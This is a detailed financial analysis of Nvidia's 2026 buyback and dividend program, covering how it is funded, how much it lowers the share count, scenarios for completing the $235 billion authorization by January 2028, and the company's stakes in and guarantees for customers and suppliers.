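When Nvidia added $80 billion to its buyback authorization and raised its dividend in May 2026, Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI compared it with Apple. He argued that Apple's price-to-earnings multiple had shrunk for years and then grown once the company sped up its buybacks and dividends, and that the same could happen to Nvidia. Vivek Arya of Bank of America also thought that returning more cash could attract new investors and raise Nvidia's multiple, since the company had returned only 47% of its free cash flow from 2022 to 2025, compared with about 80% at similar companies. Parameter (2026) reported both views.

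By Arya's measure, Nvidia's payouts are becoming more like Apple's. Apple returned about $102 billion in fiscal 2026, or 75% of its free cash flow, compared with slightly more than 100% the year before. Nvidia had promised to return 50% of its free cash flow for calendar 2026, and its September forecast implies returning about three-fourths of its net income. Lipacis also expected larger payouts in 2027, and the September announcement was consistent with that.

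The effect on the multiple is much less certain, because a buyback does not raise it by itself. Investors would have to decide that each dollar of profit is worth more, perhaps because they trust management not to waste the money.

Apple's history only partly fits this account. Its shares traded at about 15 times the past year's earnings in September 2012 and about 14 times four years later, after $133 billion of buybacks. The multiple was 19 in September 2018, after annual purchases had more than doubled, and 34 in September 2020. It was about 38 in December 2026.

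The timing after 2018 fits Lipacis's argument, but other things changed too. Interest rates fell close to zero in 2020, which lifted the prices of many shares. Apple also sold more services, such as cloud storage and app store distribution. Services made up 26% of its sales in fiscal 2025 and had a gross margin (sales minus direct costs, as a share of sales) of 75.4%, compared with 36.8% for products. Investors could reasonably pay more for such a business even without buybacks. The buybacks may have helped, but Apple's record can't show by how much.

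Nvidia's record since May gives the analogy little support so far. Its forward multiple was still only 16.5 on the morning of the September announcement. Four months is a short test, since Apple's multiple took years to rise, but a larger payout was not enough to change investors' minds quickly.

Nvidia is also growing much faster than Apple. Apple's sales rose by 2% in fiscal 2024 and 6% in fiscal 2025, so retiring 2% or 3% of its shares a year noticeably raised earnings per share. Nvidia's revenue rose 85% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, so even the 4.4% gain in earnings per share that the full $235 billion might bring is minor by comparison. If Nvidia's growth slowed to Apple's rate, buybacks would matter much more to its earnings per share, but its share price would probably also have fallen.

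Dependence on a few customers is, I think, the greater weakness of the analogy.

Apple depends heavily on the iPhone, which brought in 53% of its sales in fiscal 2026, but hundreds of millions of people decide separately when to replace their phones. Nvidia depends on a few very large buyers. Its filing for the quarter that ended in July 2025 shows that two direct customers supplied 39% of that quarter's revenue. The Business Index's *Nvidia Is Turning Big Tech's AI Spending Spree* (2026) describes the buyback as converting large technology companies' AI spending into cash for Nvidia's shareholders.

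Apple spent $9 billion on property and equipment in fiscal 2026, while Alphabet spent more than five times that in a single quarter, MacDailyNews reports. If the large technology companies cut their data center budgets at the same time, Apple's free cash flow would hardly change, but Nvidia would lose revenue it needs for its buybacks. Buying back shares does not reduce that risk, which reasonably justifies a lower valuation multiple for Nvidia.

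## Nvidia's own buybacks and dividends before September 2026

In the three years to July 2026, Nvidia bought about $120 billion of its own shares, and its board added $215 billion to the buyback authorization in four steps. September's $150 billion increase was more than the company spent on buybacks in those three years. The dividend was very small until May 2026, when Nvidia raised it 25-fold. Despite the buybacks, the share count has been falling by less than 1% a year.

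### Four increases in three years

Nvidia's board added $25 billion to the buyback authorization in August 2023 and $50 billion in August 2024. By the end of July 2025 only $14.7 billion was left, and on August 26 the board added another $60 billion, as Nvidia (2025) announced with its quarterly results. It added $80 billion more on May 18, 2026, after nine months instead of the usual 12. None of the four increases has an expiration date.

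| End of | Added since the previous date | Bought since the previous date | Remaining authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | | $4.0 billion |
| January 2024 | $25 billion | $6.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| January 2025 | $50 billion | $34.0 billion | $38.7 billion |
| July 2025 | None | $24.2 billion | $14.7 billion |
| October 2025 | $60 billion | $12.5 billion | $62.2 billion |
| January 2026 | None | $3.7 billion | $58.5 billion |
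| April 2026 | None | $20.1 billion | $38.5 billion |
| July 2026 | $80 billion | $19.7 billion | $99.3 billion |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding and because most of the purchase figures include the 1% excise tax, which does not seem to count against the authorization.

In each of the three Augusts, the remaining authorization would have lasted three to five months at the latest quarter's pace, so Nvidia would soon have had to stop buying unless the board added to it. In May 2026, by contrast, nearly six months' worth was left.

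Nvidia's spending on buybacks has varied widely from quarter to quarter, even with plenty of authorization left. It spent $12.5 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), $3.7 billion in the January quarter and $20.1 billion in the April quarter. The share price does not explain the increase between the last two quarters, since Nvidia paid about $188 a share in the January quarter and about $185 in the April quarter.

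The more likely explanation is how much cash Nvidia had left after other spending. In the January quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported paying $13 billion to the chip startup Groq, whose technology it had licensed, and $12.8 billion for stakes in private companies. It invested a similar amount in the April quarter, but its operations brought in $14 billion more. It also bought most of the April quarter's 109 million shares after February 20, having bought only 8 million by then under an advance plan, according to Nvidia's *Market for Registrant's Common Equity* (2026), a section of its annual report.

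### A larger dividend and a pledge of half the free cash flow

Nvidia had paid a quarterly dividend of 1 cent a share since its ten-for-one stock split in June 2024. In fiscal 2026 the dividend cost $974 million, a little over 2% of the $41.1 billion Nvidia returned to shareholders. Nvidia (2026) announced an increase to 25 cents with its results on May 20. The dividend then cost $6.0 billion in the July quarter alone, 23% of the $26 billion Nvidia returned that quarter.

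At its GTC conference in March 2026, Nvidia said it would return about 50% of the year's free cash flow to shareholders. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, repeated this in May on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), but said that research and strategic investment had priority.

That evening, in *An Interview with NVIDIA CFO Colette Kress*, Kim asked whether this was now the permanent plan, and Kress said yes. Huang made the commitment more formal at a meeting with analysts in Taipei on June 2. Nvidia would return 50% or more "this year, next year, and beyond", according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Taipei Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026).

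Unlike an authorization, which sets a maximum, a promised percentage of free cash flow sets a minimum. That minimum falls if cash flow falls, and it also depends on what Nvidia deducts first. When asking about the plan, Kim described it as 50% of free cash flow after prepaid supply commitments and strategic investments, and Kress did not correct this. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia had free cash flow of $70 billion and spent $42 billion on shares in other companies. Half of that free cash flow would be $35 billion before deducting those investments and $14 billion after.

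Nvidia returned about $46 billion in that half, more than either version of the pledge required. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August that this was 60% of free cash flow, although $46 billion is closer to two-thirds of $70 billion.

Kress then said Nvidia intended to return its excess free cash flow "net of strategic uses", which could mean far more than half. But management decides what counts as a strategic use, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Nvidia has met this aim. The September authorization came a month later and fits this aim better than the original 50%.

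Kress also told Kim that a total of $1 trillion returned to shareholders was "on the horizon", but gave no date. Returning that much would take about 11 years at the pace of the first half of fiscal 2027, or five years at the $50 billion a quarter that the September forecast implies.

### Why the share count fell so little

Nvidia bought back 203 million shares for $39.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to its quarterly report for July (Nvidia, 2026). But the average number of shares used to calculate earnings per share was only about 0.7% lower than a year earlier, down from 24,404 million to 24,238 million, according to its August results (Nvidia, 2026).

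The main reason is Nvidia's size: $39.8 billion bought only 0.8% of the company. The shares had also become more expensive. Nvidia paid an average of about $196 each in the first half of fiscal 2027, up from about $143 in fiscal 2026, when it spent $40.4 billion on 282 million shares.

New shares for employees then offset almost a quarter of the purchases.

| First half of fiscal 2027 | Millions of shares |
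|---|---|
| Shares at the start, January 25, 2026 | 24,304 |
| Issued, nearly all to employees | +69 |
| Withheld to cover employees' taxes | −23 |
| Bought back | −203 |
| Shares at the end, July 26, 2026 | 24,147 |

Employees owe income tax when their share awards vest, or become theirs. Nvidia keeps some of the shares and pays the employees' tax in cash, which cost $4.5 billion in the half. This reduces the number of new shares much as a buyback would, but Nvidia reports it separately from the buyback program.

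Net of this withholding, Nvidia issued 46 million shares to employees and a few other recipients. Buying back that many at $196 each would cost about $9 billion, so only about $31 billion of the $39.8 billion went toward reducing the share count.

Nvidia's accounts show a much smaller cost for stock compensation, $4.0 billion in the half. Accounting rules value an award at the share price on the day the company grants it and spread that cost over the following years. The 63 million shares that vested in the half were worth an average of $54.60 each when Nvidia granted them. At $196 a share, they were worth about $12 billion.

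This effect should weaken if the share price stops rising so fast, because each new award would then require fewer shares relative to its eventual value. Nvidia granted 49 million shares in the half-year, fewer than the number that vested, and the number still to vest fell from 189 million to 168 million.

Averaging accounts for the last part of the gap. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Nvidia bought 292 million shares, or 1.2% of the total, and issued a net 92 million new shares, so the count fell by 200 million, or 0.8%. But a share that Nvidia bought in the last week of July was still outstanding for nearly all of the half-year, so it barely lowers the average. Comparing the two half-year averages is roughly like comparing the share counts in April 2025 and April 2026. It leaves out most of the effect of the July quarter's purchases, which will lower later averages in full.

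The diluted share count, which also includes part of the unvested awards, fell slightly more, by 0.9%. Nvidia's net income for the half rose 161% from a year earlier and diluted earnings per share rose 164%, so buybacks contributed almost nothing to the growth in earnings per share.

Huang said in the week of the Taipei meeting that companies should pay workers as much as possible. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says pay workers ‘as much as possible’* discussed this alongside the pledge to shareholders and concluded that Nvidia had enough cash for both. The share awards support that view. Employees received shares worth about $12 billion before tax in six months, on top of their salaries, while shareholders received $46 billion.

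### How fully Nvidia uses its authorizations

If purchases use up the oldest authorization first, Nvidia spent the $25 billion from August 2023 in about 13 months, the $50 billion from August 2024 in about 16, and the $60 billion from August 2025 in about 14, finishing in October 2026. That is a much better record than Stephens and Weisbach found for companies on average, which bought back 74% to 82% of the announced amount within three years.

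Their average came from 450 programs that American companies announced in the 1980s. More than half of the companies bought at least as many shares as they had announced, while about a tenth bought less than 5% of the target. Companies did not yet have to publish their monthly purchases, so the two economists estimated them, mainly from changes in the share count.

A later paper, *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (Bonaimé, 2015), found that buyback completion rates rose after the SEC began requiring a table of monthly purchases in 2004. *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns* (Bonaimé, 2012) found that companies with high completion rates in the past tended to complete later programs too. Both results make it more likely that Nvidia will spend most of its $235 billion.

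Some companies announce a buyback and never buy a share. *The Share Repurchase Announcement Puzzle* (Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2016) argues that such an announcement can still be useful because it draws investors' attention to shares that may be underpriced. This motive hardly applies to Nvidia, which investors already watch more closely than almost any other company.

Stephens and Weisbach also found that companies buy more after their share price has fallen and when they have more cash coming in. Nvidia's purchases in the July quarter fit the first pattern. It bought 28.7 million shares in the first four weeks, at an average of $214, and 58.5 million in the last five, at an average of $202. But the prices differed by only 6%, and the match in a single quarter could easily be a coincidence.

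The second pattern is a reason for caution, because Nvidia used up its last three authorizations while its profits were rising steeply. Earlier, it bought back no shares in fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2022, although it had about $7 billion of authorization available. In those years it bought the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion and tried to buy the chip designer Arm. In fiscal 2023 it spent $10 billion on buybacks, more than twice that year's profit, even though its net income had fallen by more than half. A large acquisition may therefore be a greater threat to the buyback than one bad year.

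Nvidia had never before attempted anything on the scale of the September plan, which calls for almost four times as much spending as the August 2025 increase in only slightly more time. In November, the company kept to its forecast for the plan, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

### Two readings of the May decision

Axios saw the May decision as a possible warning that Nvidia was running short of profitable investments. As possible evidence, it cited two details in the results. Data center computing revenue was $60.4 billion, slightly less than the $60.8 billion analysts had expected, and Nvidia was changing how it divided up its revenue, which would make such comparisons harder in future. The shares moved little after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have been much alarmed.

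The other reading is that Nvidia had more cash than its own business could use, however fast it grew. Kim asked Kress directly about the fear of slowing growth, and Kress rejected it, saying that customers wanted more chips than they had ordered. A chief financial officer could be expected to say that, so the following quarter's results are better evidence. Revenue growth rose from 85% to 106%.

Nvidia also invested more after raising its payouts. It spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the first half of fiscal 2027, up 62% from a year earlier, and its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July. If Nvidia had been running out of investments to make, at least one of these would probably have slowed. It could have doubled its research spending in that half and still had about $26 billion left for buybacks.

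Kress's account in August explains how Nvidia could have spare cash despite strong demand. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's growth could double in fiscal 2028, but the company expected revenue to rise only about 70% because it could not get enough supplies, especially memory. Nvidia has reserved future production, but suppliers need time to build factories, so offering them more money now would not increase this year's memory supply.

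Nvidia spent $42 billion on shares in other companies, slightly more than it spent on buybacks in the same half-year, which suggests that it did not lack investment opportunities. But it also spent three times as much on those shares as on its own research, so its own business has probably reached the limit of what it can absorb.

The evidence up to August fits the second reading better. The warning Axios raised could still prove right for later years, because orders for 2027 are weak evidence of how much customers will want to buy in 2029. Nvidia expects the supply shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028, and it plans to finish the buyback by then.

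## How Nvidia pays for its buybacks

Nvidia's free cash flow easily covered its buybacks and dividends in the first half of fiscal 2027, but it wasn't enough to also cover the $42.4 billion the company spent on shares in other companies. Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in June 2026. If revenue grows as Nvidia expects, the company can probably spend the full $235 billion by January 2028 without more debt, but only if it invests less in other companies than it did in the first half of fiscal 2027.

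### Where the cash came from and where it went

The table rearranges the cash flow statement in Nvidia's August results so that sources and uses balance.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 48.6 | 21.3 | 69.9 |
| New debt | 0.0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Sales of shares in other companies | 0.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Debt securities sold or matured, minus purchases | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
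| Employee stock plans and other | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total sources | 51.0 | 56.4 | 107.3 |
| Purchases of shares in other companies | 26.6 | 15.8 | 42.4 |
| Buybacks | 19.3 | 19.7 | 39.0 |
| Dividends | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Taxes on employees' share awards | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Groq and acquisitions | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Added to cash | 2.6 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Total uses | 51.0 | 56.4 | 107.3 |

The buyback figure is the cash Nvidia had paid by July 26. It is slightly less than the $39.8 billion of shares the company bought, probably because some trades had not settled and the excise tax was not yet due.

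In the first two quarters, buybacks and dividends came to $45.3 billion, or 65% of free cash flow. Nvidia paid out 40% of its free cash flow in the first quarter and 121% in the second, when the larger dividend began and free cash flow fell by more than half.

Nvidia spent a total of $81.4 billion on buybacks and shares in other companies, about $12 billion more than its free cash flow. It raised $7.2 billion by selling some of its holdings, but it also had to pay dividends, employees' taxes and a further installment to Groq. Its cash and debt securities grew from $49.7 billion to $56.6 billion over the half. Without the new debt, they would have shrunk by about $18 billion, all of it in the second quarter.

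These savings rose by $6 billion between April and July because of money from the bonds. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the growth in the savings to higher free cash flow, but that can't explain this rise, because free cash flow was much lower than in the previous quarter.

### Customers who pay later

Nvidia's net income in the second quarter was $59.7 billion, nearly three times its free cash flow. The largest part of the gap was a $22.3 billion rise in accounts receivable, or unpaid customer bills. Nvidia records revenue on delivery but receives the cash only when the customer pays. Another $7.8 billion of the profit was gains on shares in other companies, mostly shares it still held. Nvidia also spent $5.8 billion building up inventory and $5.5 billion on prepayments and other assets.

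Customers' unpaid bills grew much faster than Nvidia's sales, rising from 45 days' worth of revenue in April to 60 days' worth in July. If they had stayed at 45 days, they would have grown by about $7 billion instead of about $22 billion, so slower payment accounts for about $15 billion of the increase. Nvidia said it had given longer payment terms to certain investment-grade customers (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) on large orders spread over several quarters.

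Nvidia's free cash flow fell by $27 billion from the first quarter to the second, mostly because customers had not yet paid what they owed. *Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End* (Ehsan, 2026), published by 24/7 Wall St., said the $27 billion had "vanished", but most of it will appear in a later quarter if customers pay on time. The delay costs Nvidia little unless customers default or payment terms keep getting longer.

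The investor Tunguz (2026) argued that Nvidia was using the longer terms to finance data center customers other than hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Sales to those customers had grown by 25% in the quarter, compared with 13% for hyperscalers. Nvidia's own explanation suggests otherwise, since many of the smaller cloud companies and startups in the group lack investment-grade ratings. Tunguz is still right that longer terms are a form of credit, because Nvidia delivers the product and waits two months for the money, which it can't spend on buybacks in the meantime.

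The timing of tax payments also distorted the quarterly figures. American companies whose financial year ends in January make none of their four estimated tax payments between February and April, and two between May and July. This made Nvidia's free cash flow look too high in the first quarter and too low in the second, so the half-year total is a better guide than either quarter's figure.

Bills kept growing in the third quarter. The October figures for bills and inventory come from Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026).

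| | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Net income in the quarter | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Unpaid customer bills | $40.7 billion | $63.1 billion | $81 billion |
| The same in days of revenue | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| Inventory | $25.8 billion | $31.6 billion | $39.7 billion |
| Supply commitments | $119 billion | $279 billion | $390 billion |

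Customers owed Nvidia unusually few days of revenue in April, so measuring from then exaggerates the increase. They owed 53 days of revenue in October 2025, according to a copy of that quarter's commentary at Boardroom Alpha, which makes the increase over the year about 11 days. At October's level of sales, 11 days of revenue is $14 billion.

Nvidia's free cash flow in the third quarter was probably large enough to cover the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders. Net income was $65.3 billion, hardly any of it from gains on shares Nvidia owns. Subtracting the increases in unpaid customer bills (about $18 billion) and inventory ($8 billion) leaves $39 billion. The same method, with share gains excluded, gives $26 billion for the second quarter, about $5 billion more than the actual free cash flow. The third-quarter figure was therefore probably between $34 billion and $39 billion. The capital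 return would have used 72% to 83% of that, leaving little for Nvidia's other investments.

### The bond sale of June 2026

In June, Nvidia sold $25 billion of senior unsecured notes, which are bonds with no collateral behind them. The sale raised the company's total debt from $8.5 billion to $33.4 billion. Nvidia said it would use the money for "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that allows almost any use.

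The bond sale was arguably cheap financing. Nvidia still had $23 billion more in cash and debt securities than it owed, and it held shares in listed companies worth another $43 billion. Its operating income before tax would have repaid all its debt in about seven weeks. Such a borrower pays low interest rates, and the interest reduces its taxable profit. In the same quarter, customers delayed paying Nvidia almost as much as the sale raised, so Nvidia in effect borrowed from bondholders and lent to its customers, who were mostly good credit risks.

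The other view is that the bonds let Nvidia spend more on buybacks. Cash from bonds and chip sales goes into the same accounts, so nobody can trace which money paid for the buybacks. But if Nvidia had needed to cut something without the $25 billion from the bonds, it would probably have cut the buyback, because Kress ranks payouts to shareholders below research and strategic investment.

Nvidia could have continued its buybacks without selling bonds or cutting other spending. It would have ended July with about $32 billion in cash and debt securities, enough to get by but uncomfortably little for a company with $92 billion of supply commitments due in the following six months. The bonds let Nvidia continue the buybacks without running down its savings.

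Some companies borrow for buybacks to raise earnings per share, but that is an unlikely motive here. If the bonds cost 5% a year, or a little over $1 billion after tax, they would lower Nvidia's profit by about 0.4%. At the $202 a share Nvidia paid in the last weeks of the July quarter, $25 billion would buy 0.5% of its shares. The two effects almost cancel out, so earnings per share would rise by less than 0.1%.

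### Can Nvidia spend $235 billion by January 2028?

Nvidia still had $227.3 billion of this to spend on October 25, with 66 weeks to go.

The base case below uses Nvidia's August forecast of about 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nvidia raised the forecast in November (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). In the other case, revenue stops growing after January 2027.

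Both cases start from Nvidia's forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, as given in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), and use the middle of each range. They rest on these assumptions:

- Fourth-quarter revenue is $130 billion, which brings fiscal 2027 to $424 billion. If revenue stalls, it stays at the fourth quarter's weekly rate. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13.
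- The gross margin is 71.5% in the fourth quarter. In fiscal 2028 it is 72.5% in the base case, as Kress forecast, and stays at 71.5% if revenue stalls, because planned price increases might then fail.
- Operating expenses are $11 billion in the fourth quarter. In the base case they grow by 50% in fiscal 2028, about as fast as Kress expected for fiscal 2027. If revenue stalls, they stay at the fourth quarter's weekly rate.
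- Tax takes 17% of operating income. The calculation ignores interest and gains on shares.
- Nvidia turns 70% of its operating income after tax into free cash flow. The rest goes into unpaid bills, inventory, prepayments and equipment. The proportion was 72% in the first half of fiscal 2027 and 89% in fiscal 2026, when Nvidia had operating income of $130.4 billion.
- The dividend stays at $6 billion a quarter, although Nvidia plans to raise it.

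| Billions of dollars | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, 70% growth | Fiscal 2028, revenue stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 130 | 720 | 483 |
| Gross profit | 93 | 522 | 345 |
| Operating expenses | 11 | 54 | 41 |
| Operating income after tax | 68 | 388 | 253 |
| Free cash flow | 48 | 272 | 177 |
| Dividends | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Free cash flow after dividends | 42 | 248 | 153 |

In the base case, Nvidia has about $289 billion left after dividends over the whole period. It can buy back $227 billion of shares and still have $62 billion. Taxes on employees' share awards would take about $12 billion of that at the recent rate, which would leave $50 billion for investments in other companies.

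Nvidia invested much faster than that in the first half of fiscal 2027, spending a net $35 billion on shares in other companies. At that pace it would spend $88 billion by January 2028 and end up $38 billion short, even with revenue growing by 70%. It could cover the gap from its savings or with another bond sale, but it can comfortably afford the plan only if these investments slow down. They may well slow down, since in July Nvidia had committed to invest only $21 billion more by the end of fiscal 2028, though it can still agree to new deals.

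If revenue stalls, free cash flow after dividends would be about $195 billion, $33 billion less than the buybacks would cost. Employees' taxes would widen the gap to $45 billion, before any investments in other companies. Nvidia could still finish the program by using up most of its savings, but the board would be more likely to slow the buybacks after seeing growth stop. Fiscal 2028 revenue would still be 14% above fiscal 2027 in this case, because sales rose so much during fiscal 2027.

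Under the base-case assumptions for margins and expenses, revenue growth of about 35% in fiscal 2028 would be just enough to cover the buybacks and dividends. That is half the 70% Nvidia forecast in August and slightly below the 40% analysts expected at the time. Growth of 75% instead of 70% would add only about $9 billion of free cash flow.

How quickly profit turns into cash matters more. With 70% growth, Nvidia needs to convert at least 56% of its after-tax operating income into free cash flow to pay for the buybacks and dividends. It converted only about 40% in the second quarter. Taxes explain part of the shortfall, and one bad quarter would not make the plan unaffordable. But if customers keep taking longer to pay, Nvidia could run short of cash for the buybacks even in a year of record profits.

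### What supply commitments would do in a downturn

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Insider attributes the increase mainly to long-term memory contracts. The commitments totaled $50 billion a year earlier.

Most of the $390 billion will pay for parts that go into products Nvidia expects to sell. The gross margins in the calculation above already include the cost of those parts, so subtracting the $390 billion from the cash available for buybacks would count that cost twice. As long as the products sell, customers' payments will comfortably cover the commitments. Kress told analysts that the commitments gave her confidence in the growth forecast, because Nvidia had secured much of the supply it needed.

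If Nvidia sells less than it planned, it must pay for parts it can't use yet out of the profit on everything else. The cost depends on when the commitments fall due. In July, Nvidia expected to pay $92 billion of the $279 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and the remaining $12 billion later.

If the same proportion of the new total falls due in fiscal 2028, Nvidia will owe its suppliers about $121 billion that year. It could use all those parts, since its cost of revenue would be about $198 billion in the base case and $138 billion if revenue stalled. But the new contracts may have a different schedule. If half of the $390 billion fell due in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would owe $195 billion, which is close to its cost of revenue in the base case. If revenue stalled, it would be buying about $57 billion more in parts than it needed.

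The stalled case can absorb this, since it already sets aside $76 billion of fiscal 2028 profit for inventory, unpaid bills and similar uses. A real fall in demand would be much worse. Suppose revenue drops 30% below the fourth quarter's weekly rate for all of fiscal 2028, to $338 billion, with the same gross margin and operating expenses as in the stalled case:

| Fiscal 2028 with revenue of $338 billion | $121 billion of commitments due | $195 billion due |
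|---|---|---|
| Operating income after tax | $167 billion | $167 billion |
| Payments for parts Nvidia can't use | −$25 billion | −$99 billion |
| Cash from the fall in unpaid customer bills | +$25 billion | +$25 billion |
| Dividends | −$24 billion | −$24 billion |
| Left for buybacks | $143 billion | $69 billion |

The table assumes that equipment spending roughly equals non-cash expenses such as depreciation. Including the $42 billion from the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia would have $185 billion for buybacks if the smaller amount fell due and $111 billion if the larger one did. Nvidia would still be very profitable in the second case, but its free cash flow would cover only about half of the remaining $227 billion in buybacks.

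Nvidia might be able to delay some deliveries or resell the memory, but a fall in AI spending would probably lower the price of memory just when Nvidia had too much of it. Kress said in August that memory is scarce largely because of the AI buildout, according to FactSet. Struggling customers might also pay late or not at all, which would shrink the $25 billion of cash from old bills.

A supply contract can quickly turn from an advantage into a loss, as happened to Nvidia in early fiscal 2026. The American government restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The charge was minor for Nvidia.

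Shilov put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how much of its commitments the company would have to pay in cash in fiscal 2028. Neither Huang nor Kress gave a figure, but Nvidia's written commentary that day put it at about $106 billion, including the $87 billion for supplies. The largest commitment outside supply is a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Ohio, which Nvidia expects to start taking effect in fiscal 2029. The buyback should be finished by then, and any cash spent on it will not be available to meet the guarantee.

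## Nvidia's investments in its customers and suppliers

Nvidia's largest use of spare cash after buybacks is buying shares in other companies, many of which buy its chips or make parts for them. In the nine months to October 25, 2026, it spent $58.1 billion on these stakes and $61.2 billion on its own shares, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the same months of 2025, it spent $4.95 billion on stakes and $36.3 billion on buybacks.

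### The largest deals

Nvidia has made at least 293 deals since 2023, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). A few large deals account for much of the money.

| Company | Business | Announced | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI developer | February 2026 | $30 billion | Nvidia is a shareholder |
| Groq | AI chips | December 2025 | About $20 billion | License, mostly paid |
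| Hugging Face | Sharing of AI models | 2026 | $12.9 billion | Agreed, under antitrust review |
| Anthropic | AI developer | November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Nvidia is a shareholder |
| Intel | Processors | September 2025 | $5 billion | Paid in December 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | January 2026 | $2 billion | Paid; Nvidia owns 10% in all |
| Nebius | Cloud computing | March 2026 | $2 billion | Probably paid |
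| Lumentum and Coherent | Optical parts | March 2026 | $2 billion each | Probably paid |

CoreWeave and Nebius are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent out the computing capacity. Lumentum and Coherent are suppliers. Nvidia reports its total investments, not how much it paid each company. About $31 billion of the $42.4 billion it invested in the first half of fiscal 2027 went to private companies. The other $11 billion or so is enough to cover the four $2 billion deals with listed companies.

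In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In March 2026, after Nvidia had agreed to invest $30 billion, Huang said the full $100 billion was unlikely. Like a buyback authorization, the $100 billion was an upper limit that many people mistook for actual spending.

Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to the startup Groq's technology and hired its founder and other staff, but did not buy the company. AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) puts the price of the deal at $20 billion, of which Nvidia had paid about $16 billion by July.

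Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth about $99 billion at the end of July, up from $40 billion in January. Purchases net of sales accounted for $35 billion of the increase, and gains in value for the other $24 billion. Nvidia could not readily sell most of these stakes to fund buybacks. About half of them by value were in private companies, and short-term restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling $36.9 billion of its $47.7 billion in listed companies.

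### Money promised

Nvidia has also made promises to customers and business partners that may cost it money. The table shows these promises as of July 2026, and a guarantee Nvidia signed in August.

| What Nvidia promised | Maximum | When it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| To buy more shares in other companies | $25 billion | $18 billion by January 2027, if the companies meet certain conditions |
| To rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion | If the cloud companies don't sell the capacity to others |
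| To lease data centers meant for others | $20 billion | If nobody takes over the leases |
| To guarantee cloud companies' leases | $3.5 billion | If a cloud company defaults |
| To guarantee leases in Ohio for OpenAI | $105 billion | If OpenAI's affiliate defaults |

The rental agreements work like insurance for the cloud companies. A cloud company buys Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia agrees to rent the computing capacity back. The cloud company may sell that capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia therefore pays little while demand is strong and the most when demand is weak.

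The Ohio guarantee covers parts of the rent and power bills for 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity on a campus owned by SB Energy. It takes effect in nine phases, the first in fiscal 2029, and shrinks over each 20-year lease. It ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively.

Kress told analysts that by October the commitments to neoclouds had fallen to $32 billion, but total guarantees had risen about $10 billion since August, to $118 billion.

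### The $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a plan for outside investors to finance its customers' chip purchases. It had signed memorandums of understanding with the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR and the bank Goldman Sachs, which would set up independent financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion "over time". Huang said he had approached only these six firms and none had declined, according to Gillespie (2026).

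A platform would raise money from investors and use it to finance chips and data centers for AI developers, cloud companies and other businesses. The chips would serve as collateral. Nvidia would receive payment on delivery, and the customer would repay the platform over several years. If the customer defaulted, the lenders could take the chips and rent or sell them to someone else. Nvidia argues that such equipment suits long-term investors because many different customers can earn money with it.

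Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) calls this a bet on unwavering demand for computing. Older Nvidia chips have kept some value as collateral, but a much more efficient AI model or political limits on data centers could turn the shortage of chips into a surplus.

The announcement mentions no guarantee from Nvidia. Fortune (2026) wrote that the arrangement would limit Nvidia's risk and keep it off the company's balance sheet, although the details were still unknown. When Nvidia reported its results on August 26, the partnerships still depended on final agreements, which could leave Nvidia bearing part of any losses.

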